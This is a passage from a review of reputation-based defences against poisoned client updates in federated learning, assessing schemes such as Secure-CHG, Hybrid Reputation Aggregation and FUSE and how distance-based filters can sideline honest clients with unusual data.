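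The paper didn't vary λ on its own. The closest test compared κ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which set λ to 0.71, 0.475 and 0 after the warm-up. With a warm-up of 25 rounds, the filter caught 96%, 97% and 92% of malicious updates. Setting κ to 1 removes the memory but also makes the smoothing depend entirely on reputation, so either change could explain the drop to 92%.

Another table shows a wide gap between honest and malicious clients' reputations, but these reputations were simulated from each filter's detection rates. Even a filter that accepted every update had a gap of 0.21, which its decisions can't have caused.

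A record of acceptances contains little beyond the filter's own judgements. It can average out occasional mistakes, but if the filter misses an attack in every round, the attacker gets a high reputation. When the filter already catches 95% of malicious updates, few mistakes remain to correct. There was more room for improvement with 100 clients, but detection was only 86% with reputation, compared with 85% without it.

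*OpenCLAW-Nexus* varied its ageing factor and chose 0.95 as the best balance between stability and speed. It measured how many training rounds succeeded when 20% of participants were unreliable, so the result doesn't establish which ageing factor best resists poisoning.

### Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, where history helped

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, report a much larger benefit. Their server finds the geometric median of the clients' models, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A client scores 1 if its model is within a distance of 3 from this point and 0 beyond 7, with a straight line in between. The server averages the scores into a reputation and weights each model by

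reputation × current score

A good reputation therefore can't rescue a model that the filter has just rejected, as it can under Secure-CHG's printed formula.

In the main test, ten clients, seven of them malicious, trained a model to recognize attacks in 5G network traffic. The full system reached 98.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84.8% without reputation, and to 78.5% with reputation but without the current score. Reputation added 13.9 points, far more than the variation between the five runs.

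R2-NNM may have gained less because it uses reputation only for smoothing, while this scheme uses it directly to weight the models. This scheme's filter also left more for reputation to correct. But Sheikhi and colleagues do not state or vary their history weight, and they ran this comparison on only one dataset.

The filter's thresholds affected accuracy more than reputation did. Raising them from 3 and 7 to 10 and 20 reduced accuracy to 55.4%, even with reputation enabled. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter being too strict, but under their formula, higher thresholds let more distant models through.

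The result must also depend on how the attackers behaved. If seven of ten clients sent nearly the same model, the geometric median would lie among them and the honest clients would be the outliers. RFFL fails in the same way when attackers are the majority. The attackers' models were probably scattered, since the simulated attacks ranged from random noise to reversed updates. The statistical support for the comparison with other methods is also weak, since six of the nine printed p-values are above 0.05, though the paper calls every difference significant.

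### Honest clients that disagree with the majority

All three schemes treat closeness to other clients as a sign of quality. Che and colleagues' filter and score both favour clients near the average, even though they criticize cosine-based scores for rewarding conformity and penalizing clients with rare data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also describes this bias.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested common filters on medical data divided by hospital or region. When six centres trained a model on skin images with no attackers, Multi-Krum gave one centre no influence, although that centre held almost 10% of the training images and its images were useful. When the largest centre turned malicious, Multi-Krum rejected it and therefore had to include the centre it had previously excluded. Accuracy was then 2 points higher than when the largest centre was absent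 and Multi-Krum could exclude one of the remaining centres.

Unusual updates were also not a reliable sign of too little data. In a heart-disease project, the filters gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients. But with the skin images, several filters gave the least influence to the largest centre, which held 53% of the data.

Malkani didn't use reputations, but we can calculate the effect of adding them. If a filter accepts a client in a fixed share of rounds, the client's average reputation equals that share at any λ. Averaging smooths out random errors but not consistent ones. An honest client that passes in 20% of rounds has an average reputation of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.06 at λ = 0.95, so it will almost always rank below an attacker that passes half the time. At λ = 0.475, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the client's reputation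 rises above 0.5 each time it passes, so a shorter memory at least gives it occasional influence.

In Secure-CHG, a poor record also reduces a client's influence in the rounds when it passes the filter. With ten clients and m = 1, if the honest client contributes an average of 0.10 in the 20% of rounds when it passes, its weight in those rounds is only about 0.03.

High losses are an unreliable warning sign for the same reason. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies q-FFL, a fairness method that multiplies each client's update by a power of its loss. The tests used a power of 1, so each update was multiplied by the loss itself, much like the product Secure-CHG uses to identify suspicious clients. A filter that rejected large updates removed 22–36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses.

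FUSE instead uses 20 trusted examples per class to check whether an update could be a mixture of the updates that each class of data would produce. It rejected at most 9.7% of the same honest group and at least 86% of malicious updates, but it requires the server to have trusted examples of every class.

A fixed number of rejections also harms honest clients. When Sun and colleagues set FUSE to assume four attackers but included none, honest clients kept 61% of their intended influence in the worst case, compared with 84% when four attackers were present. Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator watching only accuracy would miss the problem. In the crowdsourced scheme's tests without attackers, Multi-Krum rejected 35% of honest updates, as expected when it keeps 13 of 20. R2-NNM rejected 19%, so its software must accept more updates than the description states.

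Reputation can still help when data are skewed. In a test without attackers, *OpenCLAW-Nexus* found that weighting clients by reputation raised accuracy over federated averaging by 4.7 points when data were highly skewed and by 2.2 points when they were mildly skewed. These are overall accuracies, which could rise even if the model got worse for clients with rare data.

*Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who make a model unfair to certain groups of people while keeping its accuracy close to normal. Their updates look like other clients' updates, so a filter based on distance accepts them, as it does with ALIE.

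*PoCQ* temporarily suspends clients for unusual updates and permanently removes them only for provable misconduct, such as casting a validation vote that contradicts their own published evidence. Che and colleagues plan to adjust their loss measure for each client's mix of data, so that Secure-CHG can distinguish attackers from honest clients whose examples are difficult.
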